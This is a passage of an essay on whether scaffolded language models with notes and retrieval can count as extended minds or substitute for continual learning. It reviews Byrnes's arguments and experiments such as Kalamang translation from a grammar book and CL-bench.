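### The redundancy problem

Otto needs his notebook because he can't remember the address. If GPT-3.5 already has the relevant facts in its weights, the database may be unnecessary, and the comparison with Otto fails. Smart and colleagues call this the redundancy problem.

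To solve it, they change the story about Inga so that she remembers where the museum is but still looks it up in a notebook and acts on what she reads. The notebook then plays the same role for her as Otto's does for him, and it seems irrelevant that she could have managed without it. Similarly, some people who multiply 777 by 999 on paper could do it in their heads, but this doesn't change what the paper contributes when they use it. Smart and colleagues conclude that having the information both internally and externally is not a problem as long as the system really uses the external copy.

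They offer two reasons for thinking that Digital Andy did. First, its answers sometimes mentioned "retrieved information" even though the prompt asked it not to. Second, when asked about the Dark Room Problem, a puzzle about a theory of the brain that Clark defends, GPT-3.5 without retrieval missed the connection to that theory, while the versions with retrieval made it. They add that such doubt would hardly arise for an obscure philosopher, and not at all for unpublished writings.

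This evidence is suggestive, but Clark and Chalmers's story of the twin offers a stronger test. We could change a fact in the database, such as the cat's name, and see whether the answer changes. If Digital Andy gives the new name, it used the external copy.

### The agency problem

Otto decides to open his notebook, whereas the App searches the database and gives GPT-3.5 the results before the model has produced a word. Smart and colleagues call this the agency problem, and it leads them to deny that Digital Andy is an extended system. They point out that the whole process begins and ends with the App, which takes the question, does the search, calls the model and displays the answer. One could as easily say that the model is part of the App's extended processing as that the App is part of the model's. They note in a footnote that the three of them disagree about how much this matters, and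 that the verdict is the lead author's.

One reason to side with the dissenters is that much human remembering isn't deliberate either. The smell of bread may remind someone of a kitchen they haven't thought about for years, and nobody concludes that the memory isn't theirs. If a memory can belong to Inga even when she didn't try to recall it, we shouldn't exclude a passage merely because the model didn't ask for it. Smart and colleagues could reply that the process that brings back the kitchen is at least part of Inga, whereas the App isn't part of GPT-3.5. But we are still trying to determine whether the model and the program around it form one system.

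Smart and colleagues expect newer systems to escape the problem. With active retrieval, the system searches only when the model is likely to answer badly from its weights alone. This would also avoid redundancy, because the system wouldn't search when the model already had the answer. They also mention models that request a calculation from the Wolfram software, and versions of ChatGPT that search the web without being told to. People reach for a calculator when a sum is too hard, and Smart and colleagues see no reason why a model shouldn't do the same.

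These systems differ in how far the model itself starts the search. In one version of the active retrieval method by Jiang and others (2023), which Smart and colleagues cite, a program outside the network checks how probable the model's own words were and starts a search when a probability falls below a set threshold. A model that writes a request for a search has a better claim to have started it.

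The library example contains both arrangements. The model had the scaffold save the note about staff cards, as Otto would write in his notebook, but the scaffold later retrieved the note automatically, just as the App does. By the lead author's standard, the system was extended when it saved the note but not when it used the note. An engineer could easily change this by letting the model start the search, and the answer to the librarian might be identical. So the agency problem is much more relevant to whose memory the note is than to whether the answer shows any understanding of library loans.

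Part of the problem also remains for models that call their own tools, because the scaffold still calls the model, runs the tools the model requests and ends the process. But if the scaffold only carries out the model's requests until the model signals that it has finished, the scaffold controls very little. It would be odd to treat it as the centre of the system just because it runs first and last.

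### Giving credit to the right component

In *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott focuses more on what people claim when they say that a language model can do something than on where a mind ends. If a model gets its sums right with a calculator, the claim that "language models can do arithmetic" is at best underspecified. Someone who relied on it might choose a model without a calculator as a mathematics tutor. Trott proposes calling the combined system an "LLM-equipped software tool" and asks people to be precise about which part is responsible for its abilities.

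He also gives a theoretical reason. Some psychologists think that exposure to language is enough for learning to reason about what other people believe. If a model trained only on text can reason this way, that supports their view, but if it needs an added memory system to do so, language alone may not be enough. Readers can't tell which is the case when a report mentions only "the AI".

Trott doesn't think that the combined system has an obvious boundary. If it can run Python and search the web, it is unclear whether all of Python and every web page are part of it. He suggests drawing the boundary for one piece of behaviour at a time and including only what contributed to it, such as the pages that the system actually opened. This also limits the spread that worries Gertler. But the boundary then changes from task to task, which makes it harder to say what the system understands in general.

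The source text, the system's builders and the model all contributed to the correct answer about Clark's cat, Lolo. Clark mentioned Lolo in a 2003 book, and the model needed that passage, since it failed without retrieval. It also failed with retrieval of sections, because the numbers that represent a long section tend to blur its details, and the search never found the mention of Lolo. The answer therefore also depended on the builders' decision to cut the text into paragraphs. GPT-3.5 contributed the ability to read the passage and answer in English. Test organisers can also use comparisons like these, which change one component and keep the rest, to separate a model's contribution from that of its tools.

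The builders' decision matters to the question of general understanding. Trott describes a framework by other researchers that counts the code engineers write, along with the weights, as part of a system's procedural memory, its knowledge of how to do things. That is reasonable for one task, since the engineers can leave once the code works, but it may not be for general understanding. Suppose Smart and colleagues had to choose a new way of splitting the text for every philosopher they added. Then the ability to handle new philosophers would belong to the scaffolded model together with its engineers, and we couldn't credit it to the software. If the same model and scaffold could handle any philosopher's works without further help, perhaps by detecting a failed search and trying smaller pieces, the engineers would have no more claim to the understanding than a teacher has to what her former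 students go on to learn.

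## Whether notes and retrieval can replace learning

People keep learning because experience keeps changing their brains. A scaffolded model's weights normally stay fixed, so it can store new information only in its context window or its files. Researchers call the ability it seems to lack *continual learning*. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines this as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, as people do.

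If notes and retrieval can replace learning, a model with fixed weights could come to understand subjects that its training never covered. Otherwise, its understanding will stay limited to the subjects its training covered, no matter how many notes it stores.

### Information and knowledge

Steven Byrnes, a research fellow at Astera, argued in 2026 that the real difficulty in continual learning is building new knowledge, by which he means new ways of thinking about the world and acting in it. He thinks most proposals address the wrong problem because they use longer context windows and better notes to keep models from losing track of information.

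The library's note about staff cards is information in this sense. The model already had the concepts of a card, a due date and a late return, and lacked only a fact about one library. Someone who did not know what lending is would learn very little from the note.

Byrnes's examples of real learning include two game-playing programs, the Atari-playing deep Q network of 2013 and AlphaZero of 2017. The deep Q network starts with random weights and plays badly. As it plays, a fixed rule adjusts the weights so that its moves tend to score steadily higher, even though it has no expert to copy. He thinks the human brain learns in a broadly similar way. Over thousands of years, people developed language, mathematics and science without anyone to teach them.

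He then imagines giving notes to a 15-year-old. In his view, no system of notes could replace her next 20 years, in which she might become a world expert, and no context window could turn GPT-2, a model from 2019, into GPT-5.

The 15-year-old example illustrates the difference between having notes and having learned well, but the comparison with GPT-2 proves less than it seems to. GPT-2 was a weak model that often couldn't stay coherent for a whole paragraph. The comparison suggests that notes can't make a weak model strong, but it doesn't show how much they can add to a strong one.

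### The textbook test

As a test, Byrnes proposes putting a giant textbook in a model's context window, with no weight updates. The textbook would cover a whole field of science that is wildly different from anything in the training data. He asks whether the model could understand the field, criticise it and build on it, and his answer is "absolutely not".

The book would fit in a model's context window. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so a textbook of 300,000 words is about 400,000 tokens (300,000 ÷ 0.75). According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, several companies offer windows of one to two million tokens. The textbook would take up about 40% of a one-million-token window, and a two-million-token window would hold four such books with about 400,000 tokens left for working.

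Twenty years of notes wouldn't fit in a model's context window, but they would be easy to store. At 10,000 tokens every working day, with 250 working days a year, they come to 50 million tokens, or about 125 textbooks. That is a couple of hundred megabytes of plain text, which a scaffold can search in seconds. If a 15-year-old can't become an expert by owning 125 textbooks, the obstacle isn't storage.

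In a later discussion, Byrnes suggested a version that someone could run. Developers would train a model from scratch on text without linear algebra or anything that depends on it, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window and ask tricky questions that the books don't answer directly. He predicted that the model would fail, and said nobody had tried it.

Byrnes chose linear algebra because its concepts depend heavily on one another. A typical textbook sentence connects matrices with row operations, or rank with determinants, and means nothing to a reader who knows none of these words. A person would be lost at first too, but Byrnes expects her to make progress after some weeks or months.

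The test has some practical problems. Linear algebra runs through physics, statistics and computer graphics, so removing it would also remove a good part of modern science, and traces would probably remain. "Understand, criticise and build on" also covers a wide range of achievements. Few students who master linear algebra add anything to it, so the fair minimum is Hills's test of explaining the reasons and handling altered cases.

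The test also needs a comparison. If the model fails with the books in its context window, the developers should train an identical copy on the same books and ask it the same questions. If the copy also fails, the problem may be the model or the amount of material, and the experiment provides little evidence about context windows.

### A learner that can't change its weights

Byrnes expects failure mainly because of the limits of what a fixed network can do. Each time a model produces a token, it runs the text in its window through the network once, in a *forward pass*. The network computes many temporary numbers, called *activations*, that depend on the text, but its weights stay the same.

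He imagines training a network of the kind used in language models to imitate a deep Q network.

1. The deep Q network learns the Atari game Breakout over a million steps, changing its weights as it goes.
2. The imitator trains on a record of the whole process, learning to predict each move.
3. The developers freeze the imitator's weights and let it play.

If training continued for another ten million moves, the deep Q network would keep improving and might find strategies that appear nowhere in the record. Byrnes says the frozen imitator wouldn't, even with all ten million moves in its context window. To do so, it would have to reproduce, using only its activations, the effect of millions of weight changes that build on one another.

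An ideal imitator that considered every possible program would eventually find the deep Q network's own learning algorithm and run it, but a real imitator can only use the forward pass that comes closest to imitating the network. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to get the result of millions of learning steps is to run them, with a program that changes the weights.

He accepts that a context window can replace a little learning, citing von Oswald and others (2022), who found that in-context learning can imitate a small number of weight updates. He also thinks models are equally good at imitating a man called Joe as he is today and Joe after a month of studying category theory. But he doesn't think they can imitate the month of study itself in a way that would generalize to Joe spending years on a field missing from the training data.

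Even if all this is true of the deep Q network, the conclusion about textbooks may not follow. A model might learn from what it reads by some cruder method of its own, without copying a particular learning algorithm. Byrnes replies that the limit applies to any large-scale learning process, and that no form of training can teach a fixed network to carry one out. His case is strong where learning takes millions of dependent steps, but learning linear algebra may not take that many for a system that already knows arithmetic, geometry and programming.

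One of Byrnes's readers built a small counterexample. The reader trained a network to imitate a rule for choosing among slot machines, which favours those that have paid well and those that have rarely been tried. The training examples lasted 50 steps, but the network, with its weights frozen, kept learning which machines were best up to step 100. This does extend a learning process beyond the examples, but the network only had to retain something like a tally of plays and payouts, which is information in Byrnes's sense.

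Other readers pointed to research on *algorithm distillation*, a method from Laskin and others (2022) that trains networks on records of other programs learning. Byrnes thinks this research doesn't distinguish learning how to learn from learning the teacher's tricks. If you watch a friend take an hour to beat the last opponent in a video game and then beat it yourself in five minutes, you may just have noticed where she aimed. He suggests ending the record well before the teacher stops improving, then testing whether the network surpasses anything in it. One reader thought a paper had already shown a network doing this, but withdrew the claim after rechecking the paper's graph.

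### Why he thinks longer reasoning doesn't help

Most current models write down their reasoning before they answer. Byrnes thinks it makes no difference if a model works through the textbook in this way, making notes chapter by chapter, even over 10,000 forward passes.

His argument depends on how information moves through the network. Each layer uses the results of the layers before it, and nothing can go from a later layer back to an earlier one during a forward pass, so the number of layers limits how many steps of thought can follow one another. Suppose a network has 80 layers and needs ten of them to make sense of each new concept from the concepts below it. It can then work through eight concepts in one pass, with no layers left for a ninth that depends on the other eight.

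A model trained on linear algebra can recognise the word "eigenvector" almost immediately and use its remaining layers for the problem. A model that only has a linear algebra textbook in its context window has to work up from the basics again for every token it writes. Its own notes are in the window too, but Byrnes says they are as unintelligible to the model on the next pass as the textbook is.

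He argues that a student's notes work differently because the student changes. After a few weeks, she can read a sentence that used to be gibberish. If she could send her notes back to herself on the first day, they wouldn't help much, because her earlier self would still need those weeks of study. He adds that a textbook is more or less a set of such notes, and that owning many unread textbooks doesn't make anyone a mathematician.

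His main opponent in the discussion agreed that the models of the time were bad at this, but answered that writing does carry results from the last layer back to the first. A model can put a result into words it learned in training, and the next pass can start from there.

For example, a textbook may define an eigenvector of a matrix M as a nonzero vector v for which Mv = λv, where λ is a number. Suppose a model struggles through this definition and writes a note in familiar terms: "A matrix is a recipe for moving arrows. An eigenvector is an arrow that the recipe stretches or shrinks without turning it off its line." Suppose it also notes that one particular recipe turns the arrow (a, b) into (2a + b, a + 2b). In a later pass, the model can then check that (1, 1) becomes (3, 3), which is the same arrow three times as long, so it's an eigenvector. The arrow (1, 0) becomes (2, 1), which points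 in a new direction, so it isn't an eigenvector.

Byrnes would say that textbooks already contain sentences like these, but those sentences were written for human readers. The opponent suggests that further training could reward a model for explanations that suit its own early layers, and for trying another explanation when one fails. The model also keeps the activations it computed for earlier text, so later passes can use them without working everything out again. On this view, the stored activations partly substitute for updated weights. Byrnes's supporters reply that the early layers of a new pass can use only the early layers' stored results, which contain little of the understanding.

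The example involves two new concepts, but a subject has hundreds. Nobody has shown whether a model could write a chain of explanations in which each link is short enough. Byrnes grants that the layers don't set an absolute limit, since a model could imitate a Turing machine through its window, as in Schuurmans's proof, and so could run any learning algorithm. But he says that it would then be following steps it didn't understand, and that nobody would get useful science out of it that way. His claim is about what is practical, so it needs to be tested by experiment.

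Another reader suggested that the weights needn't understand the subject. They could contain a general method for learning, while the activations came to hold the understanding. Similarly, the rule that strengthens connections in a brain doesn't understand algebra. To rule out this possibility for language models, Byrnes has to show that activations and notes have too little room or too few steps for this kind of learning. The fact that each pass processes the page "with fresh eyes" isn't enough to show this.

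### Inference within a fixed set of ideas

Some researchers have conjectured that in-context learning approximates *Bayesian inference*. A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses and a probability for each. Given new evidence, it raises the probabilities of the hypotheses that predicted the evidence well and lowers the others. This is a general way to learn, so if a model does something close to it with the text in its context window, perhaps it could learn any subject from a long enough book.

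Byrnes answers that such a learner can only do as well as its set of hypotheses allows, and that a truly new science lies far outside a model's set. For example, a learner might consider only two hypotheses about a coin, that it's fair and that it lands heads 80% of the time. If the coin actually alternates between heads and tails, the learner will see 50 heads in 100 tosses and become practically certain that the coin is fair. It will still get the next toss right only half the time, and another million tosses won't help, because alternation isn't one of its hypotheses.

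*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* states a similar view more cautiously. It argues that in-context learning likely recombines and adapts representations a model already has, whereas weight updates could form new abstractions.

But new ideas usually are combinations of old ones. "Alternates", for example, means "heads after tails and tails after heads". As with Ruthenis's slots, a code interpreter lets a model state any hypothesis that a program can express, so the question is which ones it would think of. The coin example shows how a learner can fail even with unlimited evidence, but it doesn't show how far beyond familiar ideas a large model searches.

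Byrnes gives some evidence that notes and retrieval can replace only a little of what models learn in training. He says AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, which fits the theory that models are good at using concepts from training and bad at inventing new ones. People doing very original work also report that models get confused and fall back on standard ideas, and models do worse in idiosyncratic private code with many connected parts. The spending is weak evidence. Even if models could learn the same things from their context windows, companies would still buy the data for training, because otherwise they would have to pay for models to reread it with every request. The reports are more relevant, but they describe models from early 2026 or before, and research mathematics is an obvious place to check them again.

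### A database that keeps growing

One critic found this standard for learning needlessly demanding. If someone tells a scaffolded model their favourite colour, and it saves the colour in a database and answers correctly whenever they ask, the system has acquired a fact and can use it. A system that could keep doing this indefinitely, and might eventually store the contents of 1,000 books that nobody has written yet, would be learning by any ordinary standard.

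Byrnes imagines Grog, an adult from 30,000 BC, who receives a database drawn from 1,000 textbooks and has to design a cheaper laser sensor. One entry gives the safe energy for a laser pulse lasting between one nanosecond and 50 microseconds. Grog doesn't know what a laser or a nanosecond is, so the entry would help him only after years of study.

The critic objected that models aren't much like Grog, since their training gives them a broad base, and that textbooks explain how facts are connected instead of just listing them. Byrnes accepted that models already understand lasers, but said they would be in Grog's position with a science that doesn't exist yet. He said the critic would be too, if he woke up in 2100 with a database of the new sciences and was told to build the latest device.

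Whether notes and retrieval can replace learning depends on how new the science is. Most new fields borrow heavily from older ones, so someone who knows chemistry and statistics, unlike Grog, can learn a great deal about a new branch of biology by looking things up. But general understanding also covers much stranger domains, where Grog's position is the relevant comparison. A better textbook test would therefore use several fields, from slightly to very unfamiliar, and report where performance falls off, which is the most useful result and would be hidden by a single answer for "new science".

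### The saxophone lesson

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reached a similar conclusion from experience in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. He spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy up transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten at these jobs, which impressed him, but they didn't get better with practice the way his human editors had.

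Patel compares the situation to a way of teaching the saxophone in which each student gets one attempt. When the first student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes detailed instructions about what went wrong. The next student, who has never touched a saxophone, reads the instructions and tries to play Charlie Parker. When he fails, the teacher improves the instructions for a third student. Patel says no child will learn the saxophone this way, however good the instructions become.

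The comparison is a little unfair to models. His students are all beginners, while a model starts each new call with everything it learned in training. Professional clarinettists could probably get through a simple tune on the saxophone with good notes on the fingering and the mouthpiece, though they still wouldn't sound like Parker. Notes are also least useful for a skill like the saxophone, which depends on breath and fingers and is hard to put into words, whereas a proof or a library catalogue is already text.

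When Patel writes an essay with a model, its first few paragraphs are bad and he rewrites them. After about four paragraphs, its suggestions become good. The model picks up his taste from the text in its context window, but loses it when the session ends. Summarizing the session doesn't always preserve what the model learned. He found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, would often undo an improvement that he and the model had worked hard on, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

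This is a stronger objection to short summaries than to long context windows. If a model can learn something about Patel's style from four rewritten paragraphs, it might learn more from 400 of them kept in its window. Patel expected a real solution to take some time. In June 2025, he would have bet at even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any office job as easily and quickly as a person does.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has been more optimistic. Transformer reports that he said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". According to Byrnes, Amodei has also suggested that longer context windows might be enough, perhaps even for "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for a large population of AI systems doing outstanding intellectual work.

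Byrnes proposes a thought experiment in which a country of human geniuses is sealed in a building for the equivalent of 100 years, with a virtual world to live in. By the end, they would have created new sciences and new schools of philosophy. He doesn't believe that models with fixed weights would produce anything similar, however long their context windows. He thinks the models might keep up with people over a single minute, because people can't build many new concepts in that time either.

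### Notes that are good enough for work

Some defenders of notes concede much of Byrnes's point but argue that it hardly matters in practice, because few jobs require anyone to found a science. They propose that the model end each task by writing a few short memories, such as "This company prefers German", which stay in the context window from then on. It would also write full documentation of what it did and found out, and save it to disk for later use. They call this "prosaic" continual learning because simple versions of it already exist.

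By a rough calculation, a model could keep its memories in its context window for weeks or longer. Suppose the window holds a million tokens and the model needs half of it for its current task. If it does ten tasks a day and each adds 1,000 tokens of memories, the other half fills up in 500,000 ÷ 10,000 = 50 days. By then the developers may have released a better model, which can inherit the memories and shorten them. If the model added only 1,000 tokens of memories a day, the space would last 500 days.

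Writing good notes is hard because the model has to identify what information it has that a fresh copy of itself would lack, and predict how the copy will respond to each note. Early systems saved many irrelevant facts, and some models kept bringing up stored notes where they weren't relevant. The defenders suggest training this skill directly. One copy does a task and writes notes, a second copy uses the notes on another task, and the reward depends on how well both do, with a penalty for length. Most of the second tasks should resemble the first, but perhaps one in ten should be quite different, so that the model learns when to ignore its notes.

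This could work very well for the librarian, because her library has a few dozen peculiarities, all easy to put into words. But the defenders concede that, under their plan, real gains in intelligence come only with the next generation of models. For the question of general understanding, that concession matters more than the 50 days, because it means models learn new concepts only in training. Some people don't see this as much of a loss. Transformer quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from how humans learn.

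### Notes and weight updates side by side

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) directly compared eight ways for a small model, Qwen3-8B, to carry lessons from one stage to the next in several series of tasks. Two left the model's weights unchanged. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best, and ACE adds and drops entries in a file of advice. Most of the others changed some or all of the weights. One of these, SDFT, trains the model on new material while pulling it towards its own earlier answers.

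| What changed between stages | GEPA (rewritten instructions, fixed weights) | SDFT (cautious weight updates) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The subject: using tools, then finance, then biology | Improved by almost 40% in finance, then lost nearly all of it after biology | Finished at or above its starting level in all three |
| Facts in Wikipedia, over four monthly copies | Best of all eight on changed facts, but fell from 0.32 to 0.26 on unchanged ones | Fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on unchanged facts |
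| The year of company reports used to predict share prices | Got worse at predicting later years | Rose to about 62% on later years, from about 50% before training |

(The Wikipedia scores measure how closely answers match the correct ones, from 0 to 1.)

The pattern fits Byrnes's distinction fairly well. Rewritten instructions worked best when the model needed to be told a new fact, and badly when it had to find a faint regularity in thousands of pages and apply it to years it hadn't seen. In that task, GEPA produced generic advice about financial analysis. The paper concludes that prompt-based methods are insufficient on their own in most of the conditions it tested.

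Weight updates also had problems. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model on correct examples, stayed near chance on the company reports, and SDFT did more damage than GEPA to the model's knowledge of unchanged facts. Some of GEPA's forgetting also looks avoidable. It carried a single set of instructions from stage to stage, so the biology version replaced the finance version, but a scaffold could keep both and use whichever suited the question.

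In another series, models operated an email program through chains of dependent steps, such as creating a label, renaming it, and applying it to a message. A larger model, Qwen-32B, completed 46.5% of the three-step chains with a file of advice from ACE and 32.4% without it. The written lessons helped with later work, but success still fell towards zero as the chains approached ten steps.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* warns that larger models, or models that reason at length before they answer, might behave differently. Qwen3-8B ran without such reasoning and is very small by 2026 standards. A stronger model would probably be better at writing useful notes. None of the tasks involved a wholly unfamiliar science, so the results make Byrnes's distinction more credible but don't test his prediction.

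### A scaffold that retrains its model

Notes and weight updates aren't strict alternatives, because software can turn one into the other. A common method, *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Transformer compares this to adding a sticky note to a cookbook, and says that turning the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual would take an unwieldy number of sticky notes.

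Training even these extra weights normally takes many steps. Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI presented in February 2026, uses a second network that reads a document and produces the extra weights almost at once. A scaffold with this tool could turn the librarian's note into extra weights for the model.

Byrnes finds such methods interesting but says they don't amount to real continual learning. His argument about imitation suggests a reason, which is that the second network has fixed weights and has to predict in one step the result of a long training process. It may do this well for documents similar to those it trained on, but badly for a new science. A reader asked whether much larger sets of extra weights, built up over many rounds, would solve this problem, but nobody in the discussion had a result that settled the question.

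A scaffold could also train the model. Suppose that the library's system collects the day's problems, writes practice questions about them, and runs a weight update every night. The librarian would notice only that the system understood her catalogue better in the morning. AISafety.info's definition of a scaffold normally excludes anything that alters the model's internals, so by that standard the system has become part scaffold and part training program.

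Retraining the model every night would make the system more like a person, who also changes with practice, so the parity argument would be easier to defend. But the system's success would not show that a fixed model with notes can come to understand a new domain. It would be evidence for Byrnes's view that the weights have to change.

He accepts that a loop of this kind would be a genuine learning algorithm, but doubts that it would achieve much with language models. He thinks a closed system of models can't come up with useful new concepts and train them into its own weights. When a reader mentioned a recent success in mathematics, he replied that the system behind it relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, whereas people did mathematics long before they had proof checkers. That's true, but those people had colleagues who looked for mistakes.

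Retraining can also make a network forget what it knew before, a problem researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and learn the new material without overwriting the old. A scaffold could attempt each of these jobs, but someone would have to check the result every morning. If the previous night's training on the catalogue had made the model forget about due dates, the librarian would have been better off giving it a note about the catalogue instead.

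## Experiments on learning an unfamiliar domain from supplied material

Byrnes's textbook test would need a model trained from scratch with a whole field left out of its training data. A much cheaper test is to give an existing model, in its context window, material it has almost certainly never seen. Researchers have tried this with a little-known language, the laws of invented countries and the rules of invented games. Others have given scaffolded models long series of related tasks to see whether they improve as they go.

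### A language from one grammar book

Kalamang is a language of Indonesian New Guinea that linguists documented only recently. In *Machine Translation from One Book* (2023), Tanzer and others gave models a Kalamang grammar of about 500 pages and some example sentences, and had them translate between Kalamang and English. The researchers suggested that a model with a long context window could learn to translate from the book. Since a grammar describes how a language works, the models appeared to have learned a language by reading about it.

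Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) questioned that conclusion in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*. The original test used only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction. It compared the models with a person who wasn't fluent in Kalamang, but that person may have kept learning from the test sentences while translating them, so the comparison doesn't show how much people learn from the book alone. The original test also didn't show which part of the book the models used.

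Most of the book explains the grammar in prose. Less than a fifth of it is Kalamang sentences and words with English translations. In one of these sentences, *bal* means "dog", *sor* means "fish", *na* means "eat", and the ending *-at* marks the fish as what the dog ate. A reader can learn vocabulary from the sentence, or can notice that the word for fish comes before the verb and try the same order with other words.

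Aycock and colleagues separated the examples from the explanations and gave each to Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper 2024 models. They scored its translations of 100 sentences with chrF++, which measures how many short runs of letters and words a translation shares with a correct one. Scores range from 0 to 100.

| Material in the context window | Approximate length in words | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
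| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| A word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The whole grammar book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Only the book's examples | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Its example sentences, with a gloss for each word | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Only the book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Five example sentences for each word of the test sentence | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

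The book clearly improved translation, but its explanations added almost nothing. Translations made with the whole book scored 0.7 points higher into Kalamang and 0.3 points lower into English than those made with the better of the two prompts that contained only examples. Translations made with the explanations alone scored lower than those made with a word list a ninth as long.

Gemini scored 12 to 15 points higher with the grammar explanations in its context window than with an empty window. Aycock and colleagues found a simpler reason for this gain than Gemini having learned some grammar. Translations were better when the prompt contained more of the test's vocabulary, and this relationship accounted for the scores of all the prompts, with or without explanations. The explanations mention many Kalamang words in passing, so they supply some of this vocabulary, though less well than a dictionary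 would.

Gemini translated into Kalamang better with a simple form of retrieval than with the whole book. For each word of the test sentence, a program looked up the five most similar examples and gave Gemini only those. This result helps anyone building a scaffold that translates Kalamang, but it weakens the case that the model had come to understand the language, since it did best when it had the least to read.

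Translation scores may mostly reward using the right words, so a good grasp of the grammar might raise them only a little. Aycock and colleagues therefore tried two tasks that depend more on grammar. In one, Gemini had to tell a real Kalamang sentence from a copy with some of its words swapped or shuffled. With the examples alone, it did at least as well as with the whole book, and up to five percentage points better. In the other, it had to label each part of a sentence with its meaning or grammatical role. It got 40.1% right with the whole book, 45.4% with the examples and 21.0% with the explanations. A baseline program that used only how often each label occurs got 44.0%.

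Gemini did benefit from grammatical information in a different form. It achieved its best results on both tasks when the researchers kept the book's examples but replaced its prose with a standard list of the language's features, such as its word order. The improvement over the examples alone was small, at 0.7 points on the labelling task.

People usually learn to solve problems more efficiently from examples with explanations than by working everything out themselves. Aycock and colleagues tentatively suggest that models differ in this respect. If so, defenders of the parity argument need to account for this difference, because following an explanation is one of the abilities on Hills's list. But the result comes from one inexpensive model from 2024, and the researchers say their results don't show that models can't understand books in general.

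The study also gives evidence on whether the weights have to change. Aycock and colleagues trained NLLB, a small translation model, on the book's example sentences, which took about an hour on one graphics processor. It scored 34.2 into Kalamang, practically the same as Gemini with the whole book, and 28.6 into English, almost six points worse than Gemini. Gemini did worse when trained on the sentences than when it had them in its window. Updating the weights therefore had no general advantage here. Byrnes could reply that translating short sentences mostly takes vocabulary, which is information in his sense.

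### Invented laws, games and manuals

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader test. Experts wrote 500 sets of material, called contexts, and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. Inputs average about 10,400 tokens, and the longest is 65,000. Each context contains everything a model needs, so a failure can't be due to a bad search.

Some of the experts invented their material, such as a legal system with its own precedents. Others altered something real, for example by changing a mathematical definition, or used material so recent or specialised that models were unlikely to have learned it. With the contexts supplied, the ten models tested solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. When the researchers removed the contexts from 1,000 of the tasks, GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of them.

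| Type of task | Example | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domain knowledge | Decide a case under an invented country's laws | 25.3% | 23.7% | 15.5% |
| Rule systems | Write code in a newly designed programming language | 23.7% | 19.0% | 17.7% |
| Procedures | Find a fault with the help of a new product's manual | 23.8% | 22.6% | 16.4% |
| Discovery and simulation | Work out the law behind a table of measurements | 18.1% | 15.1% | 10.1% |

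Nobody knows how well people would do on these tasks. Dou and colleagues left measuring this for later because the experts who wrote the material aren't fair subjects, and other people may lack the background to follow it. They suggest giving novices a fixed time to study each context. Until someone does this, nobody can tell from a score of 23.7% whether models learn worse from a text than people do.

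The scoring is also harsh, because a task counts as solved only if the answer passes every item on a checklist, which has 16.6 yes-or-no items on average. A model with an independent 95% chance of passing each item would solve a 17-item task only 42% of the time.

In one task, for example, the context is a table of positions for an electron spiralling through a magnetic field, and the question is at what angle the electron entered. GPT-5.2 worked out that the electron was moving at 8.91 million metres per second along the field and 4.54 million across it. The tangent of the angle is the second speed divided by the first, or 0.51, so the angle is 27.0°. This is correct, and a physics teacher would probably have given the answer most of the marks, but GPT-5.2 failed the task because it hadn't justified its assumption about the direction of the field or stated the units of the positions.

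### Most failures were near misses

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, examined these failures in detail. In their run, GPT-5.1 solved 22.55% of the tasks but passed 76% of the checklist items. It failed 281 tasks by just one item each. If it had passed those items, it would have solved about 37% of the tasks.

About three quarters of these single misses involved a local rule, such as a required format, order or label, rather than a fact. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a model that must check a stream of events for anomalies. Under the rules in the context, the log must contain a particular warning, word for word, if an event number is missing. A model that detects the missing number but reports it in different words fails the task.

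None of the twelve existing methods tested, which retrieve passages, reorganise the context or check the answer, improved the score by more than one point. This is probably because retrieval selects passages that resemble the question. The question is about missing events, but the rule about the warning may be in a section on how to write logs.

A scaffold designed for this problem did better. It has the model go through four steps:

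1. Read the context and list every rule that an acceptable answer must follow.
2. Write a draft with the list in view.
3. Check the draft against each rule on the list.
4. Repair whatever breaks a rule.

This raised GPT-5.1's score from 22.55% to 28.14% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.14% to 22.31%. The gain seems to have come from the list. When the researchers gave the model a list made for a different task, it did worse than with no scaffold. General criticism of the draft, with the same amount of computing, brought no improvement.

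When asked directly for the rules, the model listed 94.4% of those that the checklists tested. So it could find them in the text, but often didn't apply them when it was only asked to do the task. This looks more like overlooking the rules than being unable to follow them. The scaffold also helped without adding any information, since every rule was in the context window from the start. But about 72% of the tasks remained unsolved, so overlooking rules that the model can list is at most part of the problem.

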